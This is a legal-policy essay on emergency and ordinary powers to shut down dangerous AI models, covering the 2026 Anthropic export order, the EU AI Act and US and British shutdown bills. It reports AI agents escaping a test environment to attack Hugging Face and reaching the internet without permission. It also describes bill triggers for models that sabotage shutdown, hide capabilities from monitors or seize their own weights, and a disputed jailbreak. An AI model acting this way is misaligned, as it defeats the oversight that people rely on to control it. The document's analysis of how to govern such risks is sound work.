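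Gross finds a partial precedent in Thomas Jefferson's purchase of Louisiana from France in 1803. Jefferson believed the federal government had no constitutional power to acquire the territory, but he went ahead and wanted Congress to ratify the purchase. He admitted the illegality in a private letter, which falls short of the openness Gross requires. The public can also take a long time to respond. In 1815 General Andrew Jackson ignored a court order in New Orleans and imprisoned the judge who had issued it. He paid a $1,000 fine, which Congress refunded with interest 29 years later.

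Opponents of a wider definition can draw a serious reply from Gross's model. If a government openly breaks the law, everyone can see that it has exceeded its powers, and courts and legislators know what to punish. If it misuses a broad legal power, it can claim to have obeyed the law, and its critics have to argue about what the law's wording means. President Yoon's removal from office, four months after he unlawfully declared martial law in South Korea, offers some support for this reply.

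Gross's model would work less well for AI threats that have not caused damage. He wrote about wars, rebellions and terrorism, and his main example is a hidden bomb. If the police find the bomb, the public can see that the danger was real. But if an official illegally shuts down an AI system and nothing happens, voters can't tell whether she prevented a disaster. They might forgive or punish her based on how frightened they are, whether or not she was right.

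An illegal order might also fail for practical reasons. Police officers can break the law in an interrogation room without anyone's consent, but a government that wants a model switched off would usually need help from the developer or a cloud company. The company's lawyers would ask which law allows the order and might advise it to refuse. The dispute could then take longer than the government believes it has. An honest official therefore needs clear legal authority more here than in most of Gross's examples.

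Other scholars reject the choice between broad powers and open illegality, arguing that law can govern emergencies if courts and legislatures impose real controls. *The compulsion of legality* (2009), a chapter in which Dyzenhaus discusses Gross's model, belongs to this body of work. On this view, the important question about an AI emergency power is what judges could examine before and after the government used it.

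### Chachko and Linos's test for judges

Chachko and Linos, two Berkeley law professors, offer one such set of controls in *Emergency Powers for Good* (2024). Like Gross, they start from what governments actually do. They observe that governments often use emergencies to make lasting policy changes, and that judges have no good way to assess such measures. Under the traditional test, a measure must be necessary and proportionate for restoring normal life. A measure designed to change normal life can't pass unless judges stretch the idea of proportionality until it means little.

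They would let judges uphold these "transformative" measures on four conditions:

1. The measure follows a severe crisis.
2. The government acts transparently and for a limited time.
3. There is broad political consensus behind it.
4. It does not discriminate, even indirectly, against vulnerable groups.

The test applies only in stable democracies with strong courts, and the crisis must come from outside the political system and create pressure for reform. The traditional test would still apply to short-term restrictions, such as lockdowns. Chachko and Linos reject Trump's border wall and Biden's cancellation of student debt, mainly because neither had bipartisan support. They approve of George W. Bush's rescue of the car industry in 2008 and of the European Union's recovery fund after COVID-19, which almost doubled the EU's budget.

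Schmidt and Kimbrell, two staff members at the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a conservative and libertarian group, object in *Unlawful Actions for Good* that fear can create a "mirage of consensus". They point out that people rally behind their leaders in a crisis and that critics keep quiet for fear of seeming disloyal. A transformative measure would outlast that mood. They also consider the consensus condition easy to manipulate. Bush's rescue of the carmakers passes the test, although the Senate had voted down a bill to help them and many Republicans opposed it. In their view, the constitution already provides a way to show consensus, which is to pass a law. When AFP Foundation (2024) publicised the critique, it called the proposal a "thinly veiled attempt" to enact progressive policy.

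Chachko and Linos, in *Emergency Powers Beyond National Security*, reply that the one American measure to pass their test came from a Republican president. They say bipartisan support counts in favour of a measure but is not decisive. They rely on the rule against discrimination and on time limits to deal with consensus produced by fear.

This is a better reply to the charge of partisanship than to the worry about fear. A rule that protects vulnerable groups would not help an AI company or its customers if a frightened public supported an unjustified shutdown. Time limits would help more, but it is unclear how a measure that expires can permanently change policy. Schmidt and Kimbrell's point about legislation is strong, because leaders with broad support can often pass a law. It is weaker when the danger is days away and the legislature has not met.

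An unrealised AI threat would probably not meet the first condition. Chachko and Linos require a severe crisis to have occurred, and a forecast or laboratory result is not a crisis. A precursor incident might count if it were alarming enough, but the break-in at Hugging Face did no serious damage. It is also debatable whether a danger created by a country's own companies, under its own laws, comes from outside its political system.

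Lack of consensus would be another obstacle to a transformative measure such as a permanent ban on superintelligence. The bill that Sanders and Casar introduced to create such a ban has not advanced in Congress. Judges would apply the traditional test of necessity and proportionality to a measure that is not transformative, such as an order delaying a model's release by two weeks. A government acting on an unrealised threat would therefore do better to ask for a small, temporary measure.

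### Which arguments need emergency powers

Wasil and colleagues wrote in 2024 that it "may be essential" for the government to have the necessary information or authority before an AI emergency begins, such as knowing where the major data centres are and being able to shut one down quickly. They were writing about preparation and do not discuss how the law should define an emergency. Most of their recommendations concern inspectors, hotlines, drills, plans and interviews with company staff. They suggest that the plans could name in advance the "red-lines" or triggers for an official response.

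The argument from speed supports the same conclusion. If the government has two days to act, it needs a power that is already in force and that officials have practised using. An emergency declaration that a legislature must first debate might take longer than an order that a regulator can issue the same afternoon under an ordinary statute. The argument from irreversibility is that the government must act before a dangerous model spreads, but the outcome is the same whether it acts under an emergency law or a licensing law. Barnett's measures need years of routine administration, and emergency powers are poorly suited to that.

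The fear that leaders will break the law is also a reason to give them some adequate legal power. A president who could lawfully stop the release of a dangerous model for two weeks would have less reason to misuse a sanctions law. But a president who believed a two-week delay was useless would be as tempted as before.

Only the analogy with war is directly about what counts as an emergency. If a clause recognises imminent danger only from human enemies, the analogy supports extending it so that the government could act in the same way against an equally well-evidenced danger from an AI system.

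Emergency powers are still hard to replace when a government would have to do things that the constitution forbids in normal times. Police trying to find a stolen model within hours might want to search thousands of private computers without individual warrants, or the government might want to cut a region off from the internet. In many countries, parliament could not authorise such steps by ordinary statute, even in advance. These measures also do the most harm if the alarm is false, so someone who accepts every argument for acting early could still reasonably demand much stronger evidence for them than for an order to postpone a model's release.

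## Acting early without declaring an emergency

If ordinary law already lets a government stop a dangerous AI model, a narrow definition of an emergency does little harm. In June 2026 an order from the US government led Anthropic to switch off its two most capable models for every customer. The government did not declare an emergency, and neither it nor Anthropic described any actual damage in their public accounts.

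### The order against Anthropic

On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend all access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic, 2026). The company could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours.

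The government was worried about a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, sets out the two sides' accounts. David Sacks, who previously led AI policy at the White House, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak of Fable that made a cyber weapon operable. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and it refused.

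Anthropic described a much smaller problem. It said the jailbreak essentially meant asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, which had revealed a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Before the launch, testers from the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private organisations had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities, though Anthropic conceded that somebody probably would one day. It warned that applying the government's standard to every company would halt nearly all new releases.

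Outsiders could not easily judge who was right. The letter gave no details of the danger, and Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence. Anthropic had a commercial reason to play the problem down. The administration had tried to label the company a "supply chain risk" earlier that year and reportedly had no plans to restrict rival models with similar abilities. If those models could do the same things, the order did little for security while they stayed on sale. Courts found a similar flaw in Britain's detention scheme.

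The restrictions ended in two steps. On 26 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again but did not exempt anyone from the restriction on Fable 5, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The department withdrew the whole order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*.

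### Whether using a model is an export

Commerce relied on export-control law, which lets it impose a licence requirement on a company immediately, without public consultation, by sending an "is informed" letter. The department had often used such letters to restrict sales of semiconductors to China.

The letter to Anthropic cited two provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other allows the government to require a licence when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. As Mayer Brown describes them, neither requires that an attack has happened or is imminent.

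The main legal objection is that using a model may not be an export. A user in Paris who sends Claude a question receives an answer, but the model's weights stay on the company's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that treating this exchange as a "release" of the model's technology is a considerable stretch. The Commerce Department said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. The House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

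The government could reply that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by sending it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers, a method called distillation. Harvard Law Review compares this to ordinary software. Giving a foreigner in the United States the version of a program that computers run does not count as an export, even though engineers can sometimes work out the readable source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not be enough to make giving a foreigner access to a model an export.

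Rozenshtein offers the government a different argument, that an answer that helped somebody build a tool for cyberattacks might itself be an export, because export law covers information needed to develop or use controlled items. He called the legal framework plausible on its face, but he wrote that the day before Bloomberg published the letter. Harvard Law Review points out that the letter targeted the models themselves and did not mention particular answers.

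The order also applied to foreigners from every country, even though it cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries. Mayer Brown calls this unprecedented, but thinks that public reports of the models' offensive abilities gave the finding of risk some factual basis.

Declaring an emergency would not have strengthened the government's case. The Harvard Law Review calls the alternative of using IEEPA, the emergency sanctions law, "even shakier". IEEPA's exemption for informational materials might protect the models, and the existing emergency over communications technology was designed to control imports.

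### Fast action with little explanation

The government acted about as quickly as it could have in a declared emergency. CEPA, a think tank, says that Anthropic disabled the model within 24 hours of a corporate complaint. The order worked quickly because Anthropic controlled access to both models and chose to comply at once. The government could not have recalled the models by letter if Anthropic had already published their weights.

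Acting quickly made the process less transparent. A president must publish a declaration of national emergency, but the public learned of this order from Anthropic and could read it only after Bloomberg published it four days later. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* warns that, without broader safety rules, the government may have no option but to issue more private orders to individual companies.

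The order also did not need any legislature's approval. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a federal judge to cancel it. The department withdrew the order a week later. A short-lived order can achieve its purpose before a court decides whether it is lawful, and a company that hopes to get its product back within days may prefer to negotiate rather than sue.

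Export law was also a poor fit for the danger. It restricted foreigners, although an American criminal could use a jailbreak just as well. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, Americans could have kept using Fable. Rozenshtein adds that such controls may shut out foreign researchers whom the company needs to fix the problem.

Anthropic's disagreement with the government was about evidence and procedure, not about whether to act before damage occurred. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that two days before the order, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory testing by qualified outsiders. Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

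### California's dispute over SB 1047

California politicians had a similar disagreement in 2024. SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and be able to turn their models off. The state attorney general could have held them liable if their models caused harm or "imminent threats to public safety", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

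Wiener wanted the state to act before anything bad happened. He told KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, that the dangers were not science fiction. He said people were already trying to cause such harms, and AI could make it easier for them to shut down a power grid or build a chemical weapon.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, but he accepted Wiener's point about timing, writing in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". He objected that the bill selected models by the cost and computing power of their training, when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also wanted any rules to rest on "empirical evidence and science".

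Newsom was therefore willing to regulate threats that had not yet caused damage, but not speculative ones. A model that had shut down a replica grid would probably have met his standard, while a forecast about future models might not have. Neither man suggested that California needed an emergency to act early, because a legislature can pass a safety law at any time.

### The European Commission's powers

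The European Union has such a law, the AI Act. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that the Commission's AI Office can demand documents, then evaluate a model, and finally require the company to reduce a risk or take the model off the market. Companies that don't comply face fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3 percent would exceed €9 billion.

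The power to evaluate could prevent a dispute like the one over Fable, in which the public had only the accounts of two interested parties. The Commission can appoint independent experts and demand access to a model's source code and weights, and to the computers that run it. It can also make the company turn off its logs so it can't watch the tests.

*Article 93* of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to ask a company to reduce a risk before it causes damage, if an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk" at EU level. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety and security, among other things. A dangerous test result could therefore be enough, but a forecast alone probably could not, since the concern has to be substantiated and arise from an evaluation.

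Article 93 lists the power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model as a separate item and requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, this would let the Commission recall a model without first evaluating it. A company would probably challenge such a recall as disproportionate if the evidence were weak.

The European Commission also has a faster procedure. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows it to take urgent interim measures over "a risk of serious damage", including keeping a model off the market. The damage need not have happened yet, but the Commission must find that the company appears to have broken the AI Act. This could be a problem if a company had followed every rule and its model was still dangerous. The Commission could still act in many cases, because the Act requires developers of the riskiest models to assess and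 reduce systemic risks, and a serious jailbreak might show that they had not done enough.

The AI Office may struggle to use these powers quickly. Christoph describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small, and says even fewer outside experts are qualified to test them. He compares the office's powers with those the Commission gained over large online platforms in 2023. The Commission opened proceedings within months but imposed no fines in the first year. Under the AI Act, the Commission must give a company at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings before fining it. The power to recall a model applies to models on the market, so it is less useful against one that a company uses only internally, such as the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

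### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would give the commerce secretary a clear power to suspend a company's development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", even if the public cannot use the model. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in July 2026.

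A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model would have to provide help with a weapon when that help is not publicly available, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control.

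The bill defines "imminent" broadly, as "present or impending", and only the risk has to be present. A model on a badly secured server could present a risk today even if nobody was likely to steal it for a year. A court might require more than a present risk, reasoning that the drafters must have meant the word "imminent" to limit the power. Under either reading, a forecast about models that nobody has begun to build would not be enough, because each order must identify a particular model.

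The secretary could begin with a provisional order based on a preliminary view of the evidence, and could issue it without warning the company if there was no time. It would last at most 45 days. A company that asked for a hearing within ten days would get a decision within the next 30. The secretary would have to show the company the information behind the order and prove that the evidence was adequate. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days. The secretary could renew it without limit but would need a new finding each time, and would have to end it once the risk had passed.

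These rules would have given Anthropic much better protection than it had in June, but the bill would not fully solve the problems of secrecy and review. Courts could not review a provisional order until the secretary issued a final one, unless the company made a constitutional claim. The secretary would have to send Congress a copy of every order within three days but would only have to publish the final ones. Another 18-day order could therefore end without being published or receiving ordinary court review.

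The bill would also stop officials, including the president, from using other laws, such as IEEPA and export law, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But an administration could give a different reason, such as the danger from foreign military intelligence cited in June, and argue that the ban did not apply.

Developers would have to report stolen weights and losses of control even when nobody had been hurt, so that the government got earlier warning. The largest developers would also have to hire licensed outside assessors, who would have 72 hours to tell the secretary about any imminent catastrophic risk they found. In return, states could not impose their own rules on reporting and auditing. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, a later California law on frontier AI, among the state laws this would affect.

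The bill has not become law. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925*, the House referred it to two committees, and it was still pending in September 2026.

### Ordinary and emergency powers compared

The table compares these powers with Britain's emergency regulations, which give ministers some of the widest powers among the emergency statutes discussed earlier.

| | US export order, June 2026 | EU AI Act | FRONTIER Act (bill) | British emergency regulations |
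|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Took effect the same evening | Urgent measures are possible, but fines take longer | Immediate if there is no time for notice | As soon as ministers make them |
| Reach | Foreigners' access to two models | General-purpose models on the EU market | Frontier models, including internal use | Almost anything an Act of Parliament can do |
| Rights protection | No hearing beforehand | At least 21 days to respond before a fine | Right to a hearing and to see the evidence | Cannot amend the Human Rights Act |
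| Duration | 18 days, until Commerce withdrew it | No fixed limit on recalls in Article 93 | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 | 7 days without Parliament's approval and 30 at most, though ministers can make new ones |
| Review | A customer sued, and Commerce withdrew the order a week later | EU courts can review Commission decisions | Court review of final orders | A vote in Parliament, and the courts |

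Emergency powers reach much further than ordinary ones, but they are not necessarily faster. Ordinary powers do not always protect people better either. British ministers using emergency powers would have needed Parliament's approval to keep an order like the one in June in force for more than a week, while Lutnick did not need a vote in Congress. A narrow definition of an emergency may push a government towards ordinary powers with weaker checks, much as many governments used decrees instead of declaring an emergency during COVID-19.

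### When no ordinary power fits

Export law may be most useful just before a company publishes a dangerous model's weights. Rozenshtein considers the weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls because they are the technology itself. No general American rule restricts them, since the Trump administration abandoned the Biden administration's rule, so officials would have to send the company another individual letter. The letter would have to arrive before publication, because export law exempts software that is already widely available.

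Ordinary powers are also adequate when a stolen model is on one known server, which police can seize with a warrant.

The gap is clearer when an agent escapes inside an American company. Suppose officials learn on a Saturday night that the agent is attacking other companies, and its developer refuses to stop a training run because the company believes it has the problem under control. Export law could keep foreigners away from the model, but the agent would keep running. The European Commission could restrict the model's sale, but that would not help because the model was never for sale. The FRONTIER Act would cover this case, but Congress has not passed it. Officials could try to persuade the company or ask a court to apply laws written for other purposes. IEEPA would help little against an American company.

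Even the FRONTIER Act would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so it would miss the smaller, specialised models that worried Newsom. An order would bind the developer and anyone knowingly working with it, but not a thief or a stranger who had downloaded a copy.

An ordinary statute could cover the escaped agent and the smaller models. It could let an official stop any model for a few days when the evidence meets a stated standard, and require a judge to review the order within that time. Such a law would do little once copies were running on thousands of private computers, because searching them all without individual warrants might require a declared emergency.

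## Proposed triggers for AI emergencies

Politicians in Washington and London have recently drafted several proposals for AI-specific emergency powers, meant for cases like the escaped agent whose developer refuses to stop it. To do this, they had to define an AI emergency in words that a court could apply. Their definitions generally require that something has already gone wrong outside a laboratory, but not that anyone has been harmed.

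### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill by the Democratic congressman Ted Lieu of California, would let the US homeland security secretary order a company to shut down an AI model. The secretary would act through the government's cybersecurity agency and consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. An order would be possible only once the secretary had determined that "a covered incident has occurred". Four kinds of event count:

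1. Sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut a model down, or interference with one.
2. Conduct by the model that its developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
3. Concealment by the model of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
4. A "loss-of-control scenario", in which the model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The examples include changing its own safety restrictions and gaining access to its own weights without permission.

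Only the second requires active damage, so the bill also covers precursor incidents. In the power-grid example, the secretary could act once the agent had logged in to a real operator's network, even if it had changed nothing there. The shutdown of the replica grid would not count, because the incident must occur outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults.) A forecast would not count either.

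Testers try to make models misbehave, and if each success could lead to a shutdown, companies would have an incentive to test less. That is a good reason to exclude test results, but the exclusion stops the government from acting on the best evidence it is likely to have before an incident. It also fits badly with the rule on concealment, since a model that hides an ability is most likely to do so when being tested for it.

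The early triggers mostly concern loss of control, not misuse. If a criminal persuaded a model to help design a pathogen, the secretary would probably have to wait until ten people had died before acting, unless a court accepted that the model was pursuing a goal its developer had not intended. Theft of a model's weights is a covered incident only if the model itself obtains them, so the bill would do nothing about a gang that had stolen a model and planned to use it to attack the power grid.

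The bill's definition of loss of control has no minimum level of seriousness. Read literally, it might cover an AI customer-service agent that learned to win good ratings by handing out refunds. The bill relies on a proportionality rule to prevent overreaction to such cases.

### What an order could require

Under that rule, the secretary may order action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident". This could mean suspending a single account, ending all users' access or shutting the model down. The order must be proportionate to the incident that has happened, not to a worse one that might follow. A company whose agent had entered a grid operator's network without damaging it could argue that a harmless incident justifies only a mild order. The secretary could reply that the "nature" of an incident includes what it reveals about the model.

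Another provision does deal with future risk. The secretary would have to consider requiring companies to be able to respond in steps when there is "evidence of a credible risk" of a covered incident. They might slow the model, disable one of its abilities, suspend it, or move the services that depend on it to a backup. This provision concerns companies' technical capabilities, however, and the secretary's express power to issue an order would still begin only after an incident.

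A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order, and would have to obey it in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company would also have 60 days from the order to challenge it in the D.C. Circuit. That court vacated the Energy Department's order over the Campbell coal plant, but only after the department had kept the plant available for more than a year.

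Slow review would matter because orders under the bill would not expire, and the secretary would not have to make new findings or end them once the danger had passed. Congress would receive a report on each order, but the bill sets no deadline for the report and does not require its publication. The FRONTIER Act, the other House bill on dangerous models, would limit a first order to 45 days.

A company that defied an order could face a fine of up to $20 million a day, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue from the technology, the smallest that the bill covers, 25 days of maximum fines would equal a year of that revenue. Larger companies could hold out longer, so the attorney general could also ask a court to intervene. The bill excuses violations caused by a technical defect if the company fixes the defect within 30 days of discovering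 it, so a company whose off switch failed during an emergency might pay nothing.

### The Hugging Face attack under the bill

Lieu's draft is dated 13 July 2026, the day OpenAI's agents finished their attack on Hugging Face and three days before Hugging Face disclosed it. The drafters presumably did not have that attack in mind, so the attack is a useful test of their definitions.

The agents' behaviour fits the definition of loss of control well, since OpenAI did not intend them to break into another company. But they were being tested on their ability to attack software, so OpenAI could argue that their actions happened within "structured testing" and were not a covered incident.

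The exclusion probably stopped applying when the agents left their test environment. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in "a controlled environment", and Hugging Face's live servers were not one. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so there is some room for OpenAI's argument. A court would also have to consider that accepting this argument would let a company avoid an order after a real break-in by showing that the break-in began as an experiment.

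The bill's definition of a covered company would give OpenAI a stronger defence. A covered company must operate a model developed with more than $100 million of computing power, make "such technology" available to third parties, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. OpenAI attributed the attack mainly to an internal research model that it never intended to release. That model has no outside users or sales, so the bill would not apply to it if "such technology" means the particular model involved.

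"Such technology" might also be read more broadly to mean powerful AI models in general, in which case OpenAI qualifies because it sells access to others. The secretary might also be able to close the gap, because the bill requires the department to update the definition of a covered company by rule within 90 days and every year afterwards. Both routes are less certain than the FRONTIER Act, which expressly covers internal use.

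If the bill did cover internal models, its reporting duty might have helped more than its shutdown power. OpenAI's agents had already reached the internet without permission during training runs in May. Training is arguably not structured testing, so those events could have been covered incidents. A company must report such incidents within 15 days of becoming aware of them, so the government might then have known about the problem before July. A shutdown order on 20 July, when OpenAI connected its agents with the attack, would have come a week after the attack ended.

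### Britain's proposed last-resort powers

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed similar powers in an amendment to Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. His new clause NC12, *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), would let ministers make regulations allowing a secretary of state (a senior cabinet minister) to order the shutdown of an AI system or a whole data centre.

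The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an "AI security or operational emergency" existed. Such an emergency exists when an AI system has caused or contributed to a security or operational compromise of a relevant computer system, and the compromise poses a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if it has a "reasonable likelihood" of leading to large-scale disruption of essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

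NC12 therefore requires an actual compromise, even if it has not yet caused damage. An AI agent inside a grid operator's network would qualify if it were reasonably likely to cut the power, but a test on a replica of the network would not. Unlike Lieu's bill, the clause clearly covers misuse, because the AI system may have contributed "through autonomous or non-autonomous means". For example, a criminal gang's use of AI to break into hospitals' networks would qualify even if no patient had died yet.

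The tenses of the two texts could also affect when each power is available. Lieu's secretary may act if an incident "has occurred", which could allow an order months later. NC12 requires that "there is" a compromise, so the British power would arguably end once engineers had removed the agent from the network, even if its developer was about to run it again.

In Britain, NC12 could also exclude internal models, because it requires the AI system to be available to a substantial number of people in the country or to providers of essential services. A British laboratory's unreleased research model could attack a power station without meeting NC12's definition of an emergency.

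The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days and take reasonable steps to arrange a debate in each House. Data-centre operators would have to install equipment to carry out a shutdown, hold regular exercises, and investigate what went wrong before they reopened. The clause contains no proportionality rule or expiry date. Companies could ask the High Court to cancel requirements or order compensation, but only after ministers had used separate enforcement powers against a suspected offence. A company that obeyed a shutdown direction would have to rely on ordinary judicial review.

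Shutting a data centre is a blunt measure because it may cut off many customers who have nothing to do with the dangerous model. It may also fail to reach the model. In the debate recorded in Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), Sobel told MPs that having data centres in Britain allows the government to regulate them. By the same reasoning, a British minister could do little about a model running in Texas.

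The debate took place on 16 June, four days after the American government cut off foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, said that order showed how a foreign government's decision might disrupt British public services. An emergency shutdown would similarly disrupt any hospital or council that depended on the model. Lieu's bill requires the secretary to consider such disruption when writing the shutdown rules, but NC12 has no similar requirement.

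### The Lords and the vendor powers

The Commons evidently did not add NC12 to the bill. In July, Sobel's article for The House magazine, *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, urged the House of Lords to take it forward. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, then proposed his own amendment on shutdown powers in the Lords. ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* quotes him as wanting to stop a "runaway system before it can compromise our critical national infrastructure". If his amendment used NC12's definition, it would not fully achieve that, because some relevant system would already have to be compromised before the powers applied.

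The government has been cautious about general AI regulation, and ITPro reported that the new AI minister would consider it only if AI put public safety at risk. But Baroness Lloyd of Effra's amendments in the Lords' *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026) would allow a different kind of action much earlier. The amendments appear to be the government's own, since one would share the powers with a second cabinet minister.

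A minister could order an essential service, such as an electricity company, to stop using or remove a supplier's product if a national-security risk "arises or could arise" from it. No incident would need to have occurred, and "could arise" might cover a worrying test result or even a well-supported forecast. The order would have to be necessary and proportionate. It could keep a dangerous model out of the grid, but could not shut down the model itself. The minister could also forbid the company to reveal that the order existed, which would make mistakes hard to discover.

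The bill treats an event as an incident if it is "capable of having" an adverse effect. A smaller amendment from Baroness Neville-Jones would change this to "likely to have", according to the Lords' *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). An agent that entered a network and then left might meet the first definition but not the second.

In his article, Sobel promised a separate bill to prohibit the development of superintelligence in Britain, rather than relying on emergency powers to deal with it. ControlAI, the campaign group that worked with him on NC12, has published a draft of such a law, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. Parliament could pass a ban like this without waiting for an incident, because it may prohibit any activity it considers too dangerous. NC12 deals with superintelligence only by requiring ministers to report every six months on possible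 causes of AI emergencies.

### The levers Britain lacks

In September 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, concluded that the British government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis" involving AI. It also called safeguards that depend on companies' voluntary promises "imperfect and fragile". According to *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, Gevao's summary for the law firm Burges Salmon, the centre wanted the government to have emergency powers to demand information from AI companies, direct their actions and, if necessary, restrict access to their models.

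The centre's claim about missing powers seems to conflict with the Civil Contingencies Act, which lets emergency regulations do almost anything an Act of Parliament can. Tommy Shaffer Shane, the report's author, told TIME that it might not be best to rely on laws 20 or 50 years old that were never meant for AI. He feared that officials would reach for levers in a crisis and find them "not really attached to anything" when they needed results within hours.

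His point better describes what officials could do in practice than what the law allows. A minister could lawfully order a company to stop a model and still not know whom to call, which machines were running it or whether the company had complied. No government has used the act's emergency regulations, so nobody has practised this. Foreign companies run many of the leading models and might also dispute that the order bound them.

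The centre mainly proposes preparation. Its 34 proposals include incident reports from companies and regular exercises with officials. Shaffer Shane explained that the centre accepts that companies will release more dangerous models than is ideal, and concentrates on dealing with the consequences. A country with few leading AI companies of its own may have little choice but to take this approach, though some people would object that it gives up on prevention too early.

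American officials have a similar problem. The Future Society, a policy organisation that works on AI emergencies, notes that California, New York and the European Union require companies to report AI incidents. But it says that "reporting is not response" and that no federal plan sets out what happens when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold.

### Frazier's limits on governors

In October 2026, Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute warned that fear of AI could make it normal for officials to use emergency powers "before any actual emergency occurs". Many American states define a disaster broadly enough to cover AI, which would allow their governors to suspend regulations, restrict movement and commandeer property. Frazier wants legislatures to restrict these powers in advance.

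He proposes that governors should need objective, verifiable findings before they declare an AI emergency. Public anxiety would not be enough, nor would a company's internal warning that no independent party had examined. He suggests findings by a technical body with no ties to the company involved, and gives the example of an AI system disrupting the power grid.

A declaration should lapse unless the legislature approves it within a short period, such as 14 days. Even if approved, it should expire after a fixed time, and each renewal should require a new vote and new evidence. Legislatures should also list the powers available in an AI emergency and leave out the most sweeping, such as commandeering property.

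Frazier's first reform might allow some action before damage occurs. He does not say that people must have died, and an independent body could verify that an agent had escaped or that a model could attack a power grid. But his example is an actual disruption, and he suggests that findings might depend on particular kinds of incident. His rule clearly excludes forecasts and unexamined company warnings, but it is unclear whether verified test results would qualify.

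Leaving out the power to commandeer property would remove what may be the California governor's most useful power against an AI company that refuses to cooperate. As a substitute, a legislature following Frazier's approach of listing the available powers could include a short-term order to suspend one model.

Many states have already adopted limits like his in reaction to governors' powers during COVID-19. Kentucky, for example, now ends a governor's disaster orders after 30 days unless the legislature extends them. Schwab (2026), in *Gubernatorial Emergency Powers*, counts sixteen states that have moved power from governors to legislatures, and argues that most of the changes paralyse the response to a crisis without improving accountability. Schwab's objection would be strongest if an AI attack had disabled communications or transport and legislators could not meet. A law could allow for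 this by extending the deadline until they can meet, up to a fixed maximum.

### Checking the evidence in time

Frazier answers the objection about speed by saying that his reforms would not stop a governor from responding in the first hours of a genuine crisis. That is true of the legislative vote, which comes after the declaration. His answer is harder to reconcile with the demand for independent findings, because a governor would have to wait for those findings before using emergency powers.

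How long this takes depends on what the experts have to establish. If the claim is that a jailbreak makes a model produce a working cyber weapon, they could try the jailbreak the same day. In June the American government gave Anthropic only verbal evidence of such a claim. An independent tester might have settled at least part of the dispute before the order took effect. Experts can also check fairly quickly whether an agent has entered somebody else's network, if the logs survive.

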